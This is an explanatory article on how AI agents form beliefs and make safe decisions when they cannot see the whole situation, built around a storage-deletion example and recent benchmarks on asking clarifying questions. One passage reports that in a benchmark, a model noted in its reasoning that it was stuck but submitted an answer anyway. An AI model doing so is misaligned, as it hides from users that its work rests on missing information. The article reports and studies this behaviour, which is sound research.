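# Safe decisions by AI agents that cannot see the whole situation

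## The basic model: hidden states, observations and beliefs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Examples include warehouse robots and language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling software tools. Such an agent runs a command, reads the output and decides what to run next. Most agents see only part of the situation they act in. A robot's camera cannot see around corners, and a program that cleans up a company's storage can read logs and settings but cannot see what every user still needs. This matters for safety because an action that is harmless in one situation may do lasting damage in another that looks the same to the agent.

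The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes one agent acting on a situation it cannot fully see. It divides the agent's task into working out how likely each possible situation is and choosing an action based on those probabilities.

### The parts of the model

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. For a storage volume (a block of disk space that a program can attach, use and delete), the state includes whether any running service depends on it. An observation is what the agent learns at a step, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A reward is a number assigned to an action taken in a state. A designer can give useful work a positive reward and damage a large negative one. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the history,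 which is the record of all actions and observations so far.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) builds the model from a simpler one, the Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the state. A Markov decision process is written (S, A, T, R), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition function and R the reward function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The designer therefore has to include in the state anything about the past that still affects what happens next.

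A POMDP hides the state from the agent and adds two items, giving the tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Many authors also list a starting belief and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step. Whether such a sum can express a safety requirement depends on what "safe" means when the state is hidden. Every action may both change the state and yield information, so the model has no separate category for looking. A pure check is an action that leaves the state unchanged.

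The belief formulation came from control theory. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) dates it to the early 1960s and credits Stratonovich, Dynkin and the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, first estimated the state from the observations and then computed the control from the estimate, and the modern model keeps these two steps. Operations researchers took up the idea next. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, illustrated it with machine maintenance, where the controller cannot see a machine's internal condition and observes only outputs that are probabilistically related to it. Two decades later Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially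 Observable Stochastic Domains*, brought the method to artificial intelligence. They found the existing algorithms very inefficient and proposed a faster one. Their 1998 paper extended that work.

### Why the last observation is not enough

The simplest policy maps each observation directly to an action, without memory. Kaelbling and colleagues show why this fails with the example of a robot in an office building. Many corridors look alike, so a robot with no memory does the same thing in all of them, regardless of where its goal is. Adding some randomness helps a little, because the robot sometimes takes the right turn by luck and gets out of loops that would trap it under a fixed rule. To do well, the robot has to use its earlier actions and observations to tell similar-looking places apart.

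A policy could therefore depend on the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, each step has four possible action-observation pairs, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten steps. The policy needs a separate entry for each one.

A belief is a probability for each possible state, given all observations and actions so far. (The term is technical and implies nothing about an inner life.) If two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is best after both, because the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. An agent that computes its belief correctly can discard the history and still act as well as any agent that remembers everything. A POMDP can therefore be treated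 as an ordinary Markov decision process whose "states" are beliefs, which the agent can see.

Shrinking the summary further, to only the most probable state, would lose too much information. An agent that is 80% sure a volume is idle and one that is 99.7% sure would both record "idle", although the first has good reason to look again before it deletes anything.

### How a belief changes

After each action and observation the agent replaces its old belief b by a new belief b′. For every possible state s′, Bayes' rule gives

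b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in square brackets is the predicted probability of s′ before the agent observes o. For every state s the world might have been in, it multiplies the old probability b(s) by the chance that action a moved the world from s to s′, then adds the results. The factor O(s′, a, o) corrects this prediction by raising the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowering that of states in which it was unlikely. The divisor Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the observation, which is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

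A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates both parts. Four cells lie in a row, with a goal in the third. The other three look identical. The agent can move east or west. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and the agent stays put if a wall at either end blocks it. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each non-goal cell, then moves east. Prediction alone gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four cells. The agent then observes that it is not at the goal, so the third probability becomes zero, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After the agent moves east again and still does not observe the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

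The agent is now fairly confident that it is in the last cell, even though both observations were the same uninformative "not the goal". Without the prediction step, its belief would have stayed at one third for each of the three ordinary cells, because they all explain that observation equally well. The step is easy to leave out. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm accidentally omitted it, which gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change between observations.

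### The storage volume

Suppose a software agent has to free disk space and may delete a certain volume. The volume is either live (some service is using it) or idle. Before any check, the agent's belief is 0.2 for live and 0.8 for idle. The agent can run a check that reads either "quiet" or "busy". The check reads "quiet" with probability 0.1 if the volume is live and 0.9 if it is idle. Checking does not alter the volume, and in this basic version nothing else happens meanwhile, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the correction step can change it.

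| Evidence so far | Weight for live | Weight for idle | Probability of live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/5 (20%) |
| One quiet reading | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1/37 (2.7%) |
| Two independent quiet readings | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 1/325 (0.31%) |
| One busy reading | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 9/13 (69%) |

Each probability in the last column is the weight for live divided by the sum of the two weights. The arithmetic is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 4 for live against idle. A quiet reading is nine times as likely from an idle volume as from a live one, so each independent quiet reading divides the odds by nine, giving 1 to 36 and then 1 to 324. No number of quiet readings brings the odds to zero, so "live" stays in the belief support, the set of states with a probability above zero. Some definitions of safety depend only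 on that set.

The second quiet reading should change the odds by a factor of nine only if it is independent of the first, given the true state. Kaelbling and colleagues use this assumption in deriving the update, when they replace the probability of an observation given the state, the action and the old belief with its probability given the state and the action alone. Rereading the same log violates this assumption. If the file showed no activity a minute ago and nobody has written to it since, it will show no activity now, whether the volume is live or idle. The second reading has probability 1 in both cases, so the odds stay at 1 to 36 and the right belief is still 1/37. An agent that counted ten readings of that file as ten independent checks would put the odds of a live volume at about 1 to 14 billion.

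A designer can fix this by including the log's contents in the state, so that the second reading correctly leaves the belief unchanged. To get more evidence, the agent needs a check that fails for different reasons, such as one that looks at open network connections instead of the log. If two checks share only some causes of failure, the second adds some evidence, but less than an independent check would. Suppose a live volume that has produced one false quiet reading has an even chance of producing another, and an idle volume still reads quiet nine times in ten. Two quiet readings then bring the probability that the volume is live to 1.5%, about five times the figure for independent checks.

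Language-model agents seldom update a belief this way. *PABU* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the agent receives the full history as a growing text and conditions each action on it. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that such an agent responds to the wording and order of the text. Two quiet readings from separate tools support the same belief whichever tool ran first, but they make two different texts, and a language model may act differently on each. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, hold that a model's ordinary reasoning can approximate Bayes' rule. The full history contains all the information in the belief, so the mathematics does not settle which view is right. Experiments are needed to measure how well a given model extracts that information. Chattopadhayay and Halder propose a separate program that computes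 the belief and shows the model nothing else, which requires somebody to supply T and O in advance.

Notes and summaries introduce another error. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises agent memory systems for storing conclusions drawn from noisy observations as settled facts. If an agent writes "volume is idle" after one quiet reading and finds the note a week later, the note doesn't show that there was a 1 in 37 chance the volume was in use.

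### Other agents, slow actions and uncertain outcomes

The storage example has one agent, instantaneous checks and a volume that does not change. Simultaneous actions are those that several agents choose before seeing one another's choices. The next state depends on all of these choices, so the storage agent needs to estimate what other agents are doing to predict the effect of a deletion. For example, a deployment program might be attaching the volume at that moment. Durative actions take time, during which the state can change. A volume that was idle when a long deletion job began may be live before the job reaches it, so a belief that was right at the start may no longer be right. Outcomes are non-deterministic when the same action in the same state can produce different results. The deletion command may succeed, fail or stop halfway, and the agent then has to form a belief about what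 its own action did. The basic model can already represent non-deterministic outcomes, because T assigns probabilities to several next states. Kaelbling and colleagues contrast this with planners that only list the possible outcomes, and so cannot distinguish a likely failure from an unlikely one.

### An unknown state and unknown rules

All the calculations so far take T and O as given. Kaelbling and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, describing their problem as acting well given "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. The agent does not know which state it is in, but it knows how states change and how observations arise. For example, a robot whose moves fail one time in ten cannot be sure whether its next move will work, but it fits this description as long as the one-in-ten figure in its model is right.

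An agent that has the rules wrong can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong probability. Suppose a live volume reads quiet with probability 0.4, but the agent assumes 0.1. After one quiet reading, the agent computes a 2.7% probability that the volume is live, when the correct probability is 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%. The agent cannot detect the mistake from the result alone.

Fang and Ke tested how such errors affect language-model agents. They built simulated tasks, each with a basic and a perturbed version, and measured how often an agent succeeded within 100 steps. In one task, the agent steers a robot arm to a target. The perturbed version adds a constant offset to every command, so the arm doesn't go exactly where the agent sends it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, two variants of a planner that revises its plan after failed attempts fell from 100% success on the basic version to 12%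 and 6% on the perturbed one. Fang and Ke's own method, which prompts the model to run test movements before it plans, reached 22% on the perturbed version with GPT-4o and 80% with Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

Some of their "perturbed" tasks keep the rules the same and only hide part of the state. In a block-stacking task, the agent does not know at first what its inventory holds. On the single-stack version, one of the two planner variants, again with GPT-4o, dropped from 80% to 4%. Hidden facts and wrong rules can evidently both ruin a plan, but they call for different remedies. The agent can find out what is in its inventory by looking once. To discover the offset, it has to move the arm and compare where it went with where it should have gone, then revise its expectations about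 every later command. The value of looking or testing before committing to a plan is a separate calculation.

An agent can treat ignorance of the rules as ignorance of the state if a designer can list the rules that might hold, for instance that the check misses either 10% or 40% of live volumes. The true rule becomes one more hidden part of the state, and the agent updates its belief about that too. This works only if the right rule is on the list. If nobody can write the list, the agent or its designers must learn the rules from experience. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) aims to do this by inferring the transition, observation and reward functions, and the starting probabilities, from records that never include the state.

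## Forming beliefs and gathering information before acting

Whether an agent should act now or look again depends on its belief, which gives the probability of each state, and on how bad a mistake would be and the drawbacks of looking again. The value of information combines these factors. It is the reward an agent can expect if it acts after an observation, minus the reward it can expect if it acts without one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966).

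Let Q(b, a) be the expected reward of taking action a under belief b, and let bₒ be the belief after observing o. Then

value of information = Σₒ Pr(o | b) maxₐ Q(bₒ, a) − maxₐ Q(b, a)

In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each possible observation, while in the second it picks one action now, without observing. The difference is never negative for an agent that updates correctly, because it can always ignore what it saw. The difference is zero when no possible observation would change the agent's choice. An observation is worth making if its value outweighs the resources needed to obtain it.

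### What a check is worth to the storage agent

Suppose the storage agent's reward is 1 for deleting an idle volume, −50 for deleting a live one, 0 for leaving the volume alone and −0.2 for each check. If p is the probability that the volume is live, the expected reward for deletion is (1 − p) − 50p, or 1 − 51p. This is positive only when p is below 1/51, about 2%. At the starting belief of 20%, the expected reward is −9.2, so the agent should leave the volume alone.

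A check that never erred would be worth 0.8, because 80% of the time it would find the volume idle and let the agent earn 1. No real check can be worth more than that. The agent's own check is worth nothing if it can be run only once. A quiet reading lowers the probability of "live" to 1/37, or 2.7%, which is still above the threshold, and a busy reading raises it. The agent leaves the volume alone either way, so running the check just makes it 0.2 worse off.

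The result is different if the agent can check twice. It stops if the first reading is busy, checks again if it is quiet, and deletes the volume only after two quiet readings. If the checks are independent, the probability that the volume is idle and reads quiet twice is 0.648, and the probability that it is live and reads quiet twice is 0.002. Deletions therefore contribute 0.648 × 1 − 0.002 × 50 = 0.548 on average. The agent always makes the first check and makes the second with probability 0.74, so checking subtracts 0.348 on average, which leaves the plan with an expected value of 0.20.

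An agent that looks only one step ahead never finds this plan. It compares the first check with acting at once, sees a cost of 0.2 and no benefit, and stops. Yet after one quiet reading, a second check would be worth 0.74. To see this in advance, the agent has to count the later choices that an observation makes possible. The Bellman equation, which Fang and Ke give in its POMDP form, does so:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

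V(b) is the best total reward obtainable from belief b, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Solving the equation with γ set to 1 also gives a slightly better plan for the storage agent. A quiet reading followed by a busy one returns the odds to exactly 1 to 4, so the agent can start again, and this option raises the plan's value to about 0.22. After two quiet readings, the agent should delete, because a third check would add less than 0.1 to the reward, and 0.2 would be deducted for making it.

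These results hold only if the checks are as good as the agent assumes. With the partly dependent checks of the previous section, two quiet readings leave a 1.5% chance that the volume is live, and deleting it is still barely worthwhile. But deletions now add only 0.148 in value while the checks still subtract 0.348, so the agent would have done better not to start checking. A wrong model of the checks does more harm. If each check misses 40% of live volumes but the agent assumes 10%, it still computes a value of 0.20 for a plan whose true value is −1.31. Readings also become less reliable with age, since a service may start using the volume after the check.

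### From observations to beliefs

When a language-model agent acts badly, it is hard to tell whether the model misjudged the situation or judged it well but chose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these failures. They call the first an observation-belief gap and the second a belief-action gap.

The experiments used three games with hidden information. In the simplest, the model repeatedly plays a two-action game with a known payoff table against an opponent whose fixed mix of actions it has to infer. The second is an enlarged version of Kuhn poker with three players, twenty numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. Each player's cards are hidden from the others. The third, The Chameleon, is a four-player party game. Everyone but the "chameleon" knows a secret word, each player gives a one-word clue, and the players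 then vote on who the chameleon is.

Sobotka and colleagues measured a language model's beliefs in two ways. For the verbal probe, they asked it about the hidden fact, such as which card an opponent held. For the internal probe, they used its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process text. They trained a linear model, which computes weighted sums of those numbers, to predict the hidden fact just before the language model chose its action. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose weights are publicly downloadable.

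For four of five hidden facts, the internal probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder readout. A model's stated confidence can therefore be a poor guide to the information it has.

The internal estimates were also less accurate when the opponent's strategies were more complicated. The opponent was one of two types, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the model only had to match the record of play to one of two stated strategies, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds.

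Beliefs also drifted from Bayes' rule as play went on. The researchers compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. For internal beliefs, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games, and by the third turn of the other two. The changes also became too small. In the storage example, a busy reading should multiply the odds of "live" by nine. If two quiet readings have put the odds at 1 to 324, a busy one should raise them to 1 to 36, which is too high for deletion. An agent that makes only half the proper change in log-odds multiplies the odds by three instead, arrives at 1 to 108, and deletes the volume.

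### From beliefs to actions

To measure the belief-action gap, Sobotka and colleagues used the internal probe to decode Llama's belief about the opponent's strategy in the two-action games. They then computed the best reply to that belief and compared its expected payoff with that of Llama's own play. The computed reply did better in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random choice to optimal play, and the computed replies would have captured 96.2% of the improvement still available.

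A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a form the model's next computation could easily read, but not that the model uses it. The model may not even have worked the information out, since the probe could be doing the inference itself. To test for that, the researchers trained a second linear predictor on the raw record of play and payoffs. This predictor stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium strategies, where the probe did well, so the model had evidently done some of the inference there. But the predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than the frequency of each past action and is the target behind the 95% figure. That figure is good evidence that the models earned less than the record in front of them allowed, but weaker evidence that they had worked out a belief and then disregarded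 it.

A more direct test of whether the models use the information is to alter their hidden states and watch their actions. When the researchers pushed the hidden states in the direction the probe had found, the model's play shifted as expected in about 70% of trials of the two-action games. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%, which is chance. Sobotka and colleagues leave open whether the models make little use of the information or the probe's direction captures only part of what they use.

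Some of the shortfall came from Llama's bias toward the label "A". Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled "A" and a much lower one when it was labeled "B", and the bias followed the letter when the researchers swapped the labels.

Newer commercial models did better on the tests that need no access to hidden states. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias. Their updates also drifted from Bayes' rule more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, which did not write out its reasoning first, largely closed the payoff gap in tests with two actions, but the gap returned with three.

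Computing the belief outside the model and giving it to the model, as Chattopadhayay and Halder propose, may not fix the problem. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' actions changed a good deal but their payoffs did not consistently improve. A storage agent told that a volume is live with probability 2.7% still has to compare that number with 1/51, or about 2%, and could miss that it is higher because 2.7% sounds small. If a designer can put numbers on the consequences of each action, ordinary code can make the comparison too.

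AI agents can also play badly when no information is hidden. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four, where both players see the whole board. Each model played ten games against a search program of moderate strength, and none won a game.

### Prompting an agent to investigate

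In the games above, the model receives evidence whether or not it looks for it. A working agent often has to gather evidence itself, and may fail to do so. For example, agents playing Civilization VI can leave parts of the game's state unqueried. In Fang and Ke's method, InfoSeeker, the model runs new tests before every plan and summarises the results for itself.

The comparison includes the offset robot arm and the block stacking with a hidden inventory, as well as a mobile robot with reversed controls and a paint-mixing task with a dirty container or wrongly labelled tubes. The table shows the percentage of tasks that InfoSeeker and the best of four rival methods completed within 100 steps.

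| Task | Gemini Flash 2.0: best rival | Gemini Flash 2.0: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best rival | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, normal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Robot arm, offset | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Mobile robot, normal | 100 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Mobile robot, reversed controls | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Paint mixing, normal | 64 | 76 | 76 | 84 |
| Paint mixing, dirty container | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
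| Paint mixing, wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| One stack of blocks, normal | 86 | 82 | 80 | 84 |
| One stack, inventory hidden | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
| Several stacks, normal | 50 | 42 | 48 | 38 |
| Several stacks, inventory hidden | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from one task with one model, the offset robot arm with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the lead on the same task was 10 points. Averaged over the six perturbed versions, InfoSeeker's lead over the best rival is 28 points with Gemini and 11 with GPT-4o. With several stacks of blocks, InfoSeeker did worse than the best rival, by 24 points in one case.

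The supporting experiments are better evidence for the idea than the headline result. Fang and Ke gave the rivals the same warning that InfoSeeker received, that something might be wrong. On the single stack with a hidden inventory, the best rival still reached only 28%, against 62% for InfoSeeker, which suggests that the lack of a warning was not the only reason the rivals had failed. In a separate comparison on that task, a plain planner succeeded 42% of the time after 310 steps, and adding only the instruction to investigate raised this to 82%. Evidently, knowing that the world may differ from its model helps an agent much less than acting to find out how it differs.

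However, InfoSeeker does not assess whether a test is worth running. It investigates before every plan, in simulations where a test movement uses a few steps and breaks nothing. The storage agent could also test whether a volume is in use by detaching it and waiting for something to fail. This would be informative but might do as much damage as the mistake it was meant to prevent.

### Asking a person, and setting a threshold for it

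Much of what an agent needs to know isn't recorded anywhere it can look. Asking a person is then another kind of observation, which interrupts them, takes time and sometimes gives a wrong answer. If the volume's owner always answers correctly, asking before any check is worth 0.8. The best checking plan is worth 0.22, so the agent should go straight to the owner if the interruption reduces the value of asking by less than about 0.58. After two quiet readings, asking is worth only 0.15, because the answer would change the decision in one case in 325.

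Owners make mistakes, and even a low error rate sharply reduces the value of asking them. Suppose the owner recognises every idle volume but wrongly releases one in twenty live volumes. Deleting whatever the owner releases then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.3, down from 0.8 if the owner made no mistakes.

Deferring goes further than asking, because the agent hands over the decision itself. This makes sense when the agent is unsure of the losses as well as the state. If the loss from deleting a live volume might be 500 instead of 50, the threshold for deletion drops from 1/51 to 1/501, and the 1/325 probability that the volume is live after two quiet readings is no longer low enough. The agent cannot learn which loss is right by checking the volume again.

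When designers can't specify the probabilities, they can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a rule for when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied it to language-model planners, and *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended it to teams of robots. The planner treats each decision as a multiple-choice question and scores every option. The robot acts if the method leaves exactly one acceptable option, and asks another robot or a person if it leaves several.

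The designer sets the threshold using past tasks with known answers. In the standard procedure, the designer subtracts the correct option's score from 1 for each task. With 99 tasks and a target of 95%, the designer then takes the 95th smallest of these differences. If it is 0.85, the agent will keep every option that scores at least 0.15. When it scores "delete" at 0.8 and "leave" at 0.2, it keeps both and asks. When the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, it keeps only "delete" and goes ahead. If new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, the correct option will be among those kept at least 95% of the time, even when the scores are badly calibrated, though bad scores make the agent ask more often.

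However, the guarantee is an average over tasks and counts all errors equally. A 95% target permits one error in twenty tasks. If each of those errors deleted a live volume, the average loss would be 2.5 per task, three times what an agent could earn with perfect knowledge of the state. The method lets a designer choose how often the agent may be wrong, but the designer still has to derive that rate from the losses involved.

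### Too few questions, and the wrong ones

Most agents in use today have no such threshold, so whether they ask a question depends on the model. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored language-model assistants on asking clarifying questions. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10%. Four models that were new at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

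Asking in the middle of a long task is harder, because the agent has to notice that something is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who knew the missing facts but revealed one only when a question targeted it. Recall is the share of missing facts that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a missing fact. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

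| Task type and model | Passes with all facts given | Passes when it must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
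| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The paper's text gives the best pass rates as 38% and 12%, but its table gives 39.3% and 9.4%. The drop is so steep partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, so missing one fact out of four is enough to fail. In ordinary work an agent can often guess a missing detail correctly, so the pass rates would overstate the harm. Recall is more informative, and no model asked about 40% or more of the missing facts in the programming tasks.

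Their analysis of failed runs found something close to the belief-action gap. In 45% of Claude's failures that the automated judge classed as misalignment with the task, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing. Better instructions about when to ask might help a model that recognises it is stuck, but would do little for one that doesn't notice missing information.

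An agent also has to investigate its environment before it can ask good questions. When Trinh et al. let Claude question the colleague during the database tasks but gave it no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

More recent models still rarely ask questions, and many of the questions they do ask are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that called for finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had no bearing on the requirements. Simply telling such agents to ask more would produce more unnecessary questions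 along with the useful ones.

In 9% of cases the simulated user's reply also conflicted with the task, and those runs scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. In one task the agent asked which year the user meant. The website had data only for 2024, which the agent could have found by looking. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, and all four runs failed.

### The timing of a question

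An answer is useless to the storage agent once the volume is gone. Most work is less final, and Gulati and colleagues measured how fast an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They reasoned that if a fraction C of the actions so far depended on the missing information, the answer can be worth at most (1 − C) times its initial value.

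On one set of short tool-using tasks, how quickly an answer lost its value depended on what information was missing. When the agent did not know what it was supposed to produce, it succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time without an answer, 78% with an answer at the 10% mark of the task, 50% at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark. When it did not know which data to use, an early answer raised success from 33% to 46%, and the benefit faded more slowly. An answer at the 90% mark lowered success to 25%, compared with 33% without an answer. A late answer may hurt because the agent throws away usable work or runs out of steps, though an ideal agent would never do worse for learning something. The groups had only 5 to 28 task-and-model pairs each, so a difference of eight points may be due to chance.

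The paper's results contradict the stronger claim in its abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On a set of programming tasks where the agent lacked a rule it had to obey, it succeeded 68% of the time with an answer at the 90% mark and 56% of the time with no answer.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is far too late to ask about a misunderstood goal. Every task had something missing, so asking in half of them is not excessive, although the paper labels GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier".

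Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a missing fact, a penalty of 0.1 for each that did not, and a final reward for the share of facts found. On held-out tasks, the model asked better questions and had a higher pass rate. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming, and vice versa. Leaving the final reward aside, these numbers set a fixed threshold, since a question raises the expected reward only when it has more than a one in four chance of hitting a missing fact. The storage agent would need a threshold that varies with the stakes, because a question with a one in fifty chance of revealing a live volume is worth asking when the mistake would do 50 units of harm and the interruption 0.2.

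## What counts as safe when the state is hidden

So far, the storage agent has avoided deleting live volumes only because each such deletion earns a reward of −50. This penalty does not limit how often the agent deletes one. The 0.002 probability of deleting a live volume under the two-reading plan is a by-product of the rewards. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) argues that no penalty, even a large one, guarantees a bound on the probability of a violation. A designer who wants a bound has to state it as a separate requirement, which the policy must meet even if it earns less reward.

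### Four requirements

An expected-cost limit caps the average damage. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the usual form. A cost function, kept apart from the reward, assigns a cost of zero or more to each action in each state, and the policy must satisfy

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ c

where Cₜ is the cost at step t and c is the budget. The average runs over everything the agent does not know at the start, including the observations it has yet to make.

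A chance constraint limits the probability that something unsafe ever happens. In *ConstrainedZero* (2024), the designer lists a failure set F of state-action pairs, such as deleting a volume while it is live, and requires

Pr(the agent ever enters F) ≤ Δ

The probability on the left is the policy's execution risk, which Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived for POMDPs in *RAO*. People in aviation and finance find Δ easy to choose because their industries often state requirements as target failure probabilities.

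Conditional value at risk is the average damage in the worst fraction α of runs. If D is the total damage in a run, the requirement is

min over z of { z + E[max(D − z, 0)] ÷ α } ≤ d

The z that gives the minimum is the level of damage at which the worst runs begin, and the other term is their average excess over that level. When α = 1, the minimum equals the ordinary expected damage. As α shrinks, the minimum approaches the damage in the worst possible run.

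Almost-sure safety requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state to be zero. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, combine it with a goal:

Pr(AVOID) = 0 and Pr(REACH) = 1

AVOID is the event of reaching an unsafe state, and REACH is the event of reaching a goal state. Without a condition on REACH, an agent that never did anything useful could often count as safe.

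### The storage agent under each requirement

In the table, the agent deletes the volume after a set number of independent quiet readings and leaves it alone at the first busy one. The last column is the plan's expected reward after subtracting 0.2 for each check.

| Plan | Probability of deleting a live volume | Expected damage | Average damage in the worst 1% of runs | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
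| Delete after one quiet reading | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | −0.48 |
| Delete after two | 0.002 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Delete after three | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Delete after four | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| Leave alone, no checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer limits expected damage to 0.15, the probability of failure to 0.001, or average damage in the worst 1% of runs to 5. The two-reading plan meets the first limit but breaks the other two. The three-reading plan meets all three, but has less than half the value. Almost-sure safety rules out every plan that deletes, even one that waits for a thousand quiet readings, because "live" never leaves the belief support.

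The requirements also differ in how they treat the size of a loss. If losing a live volume did 50,000 units of damage instead of 50, the three-reading plan would still meet the chance constraint, which limits only the probability of failure. But its expected damage would be 10 and its worst-1% average 1,000, both over their limits. An agent that slowed down a service in every run, doing 0.1 units of damage each time, would meet the expected-damage and worst-1% limits but break the chance constraint if the designer had listed a slowdown as a failure.

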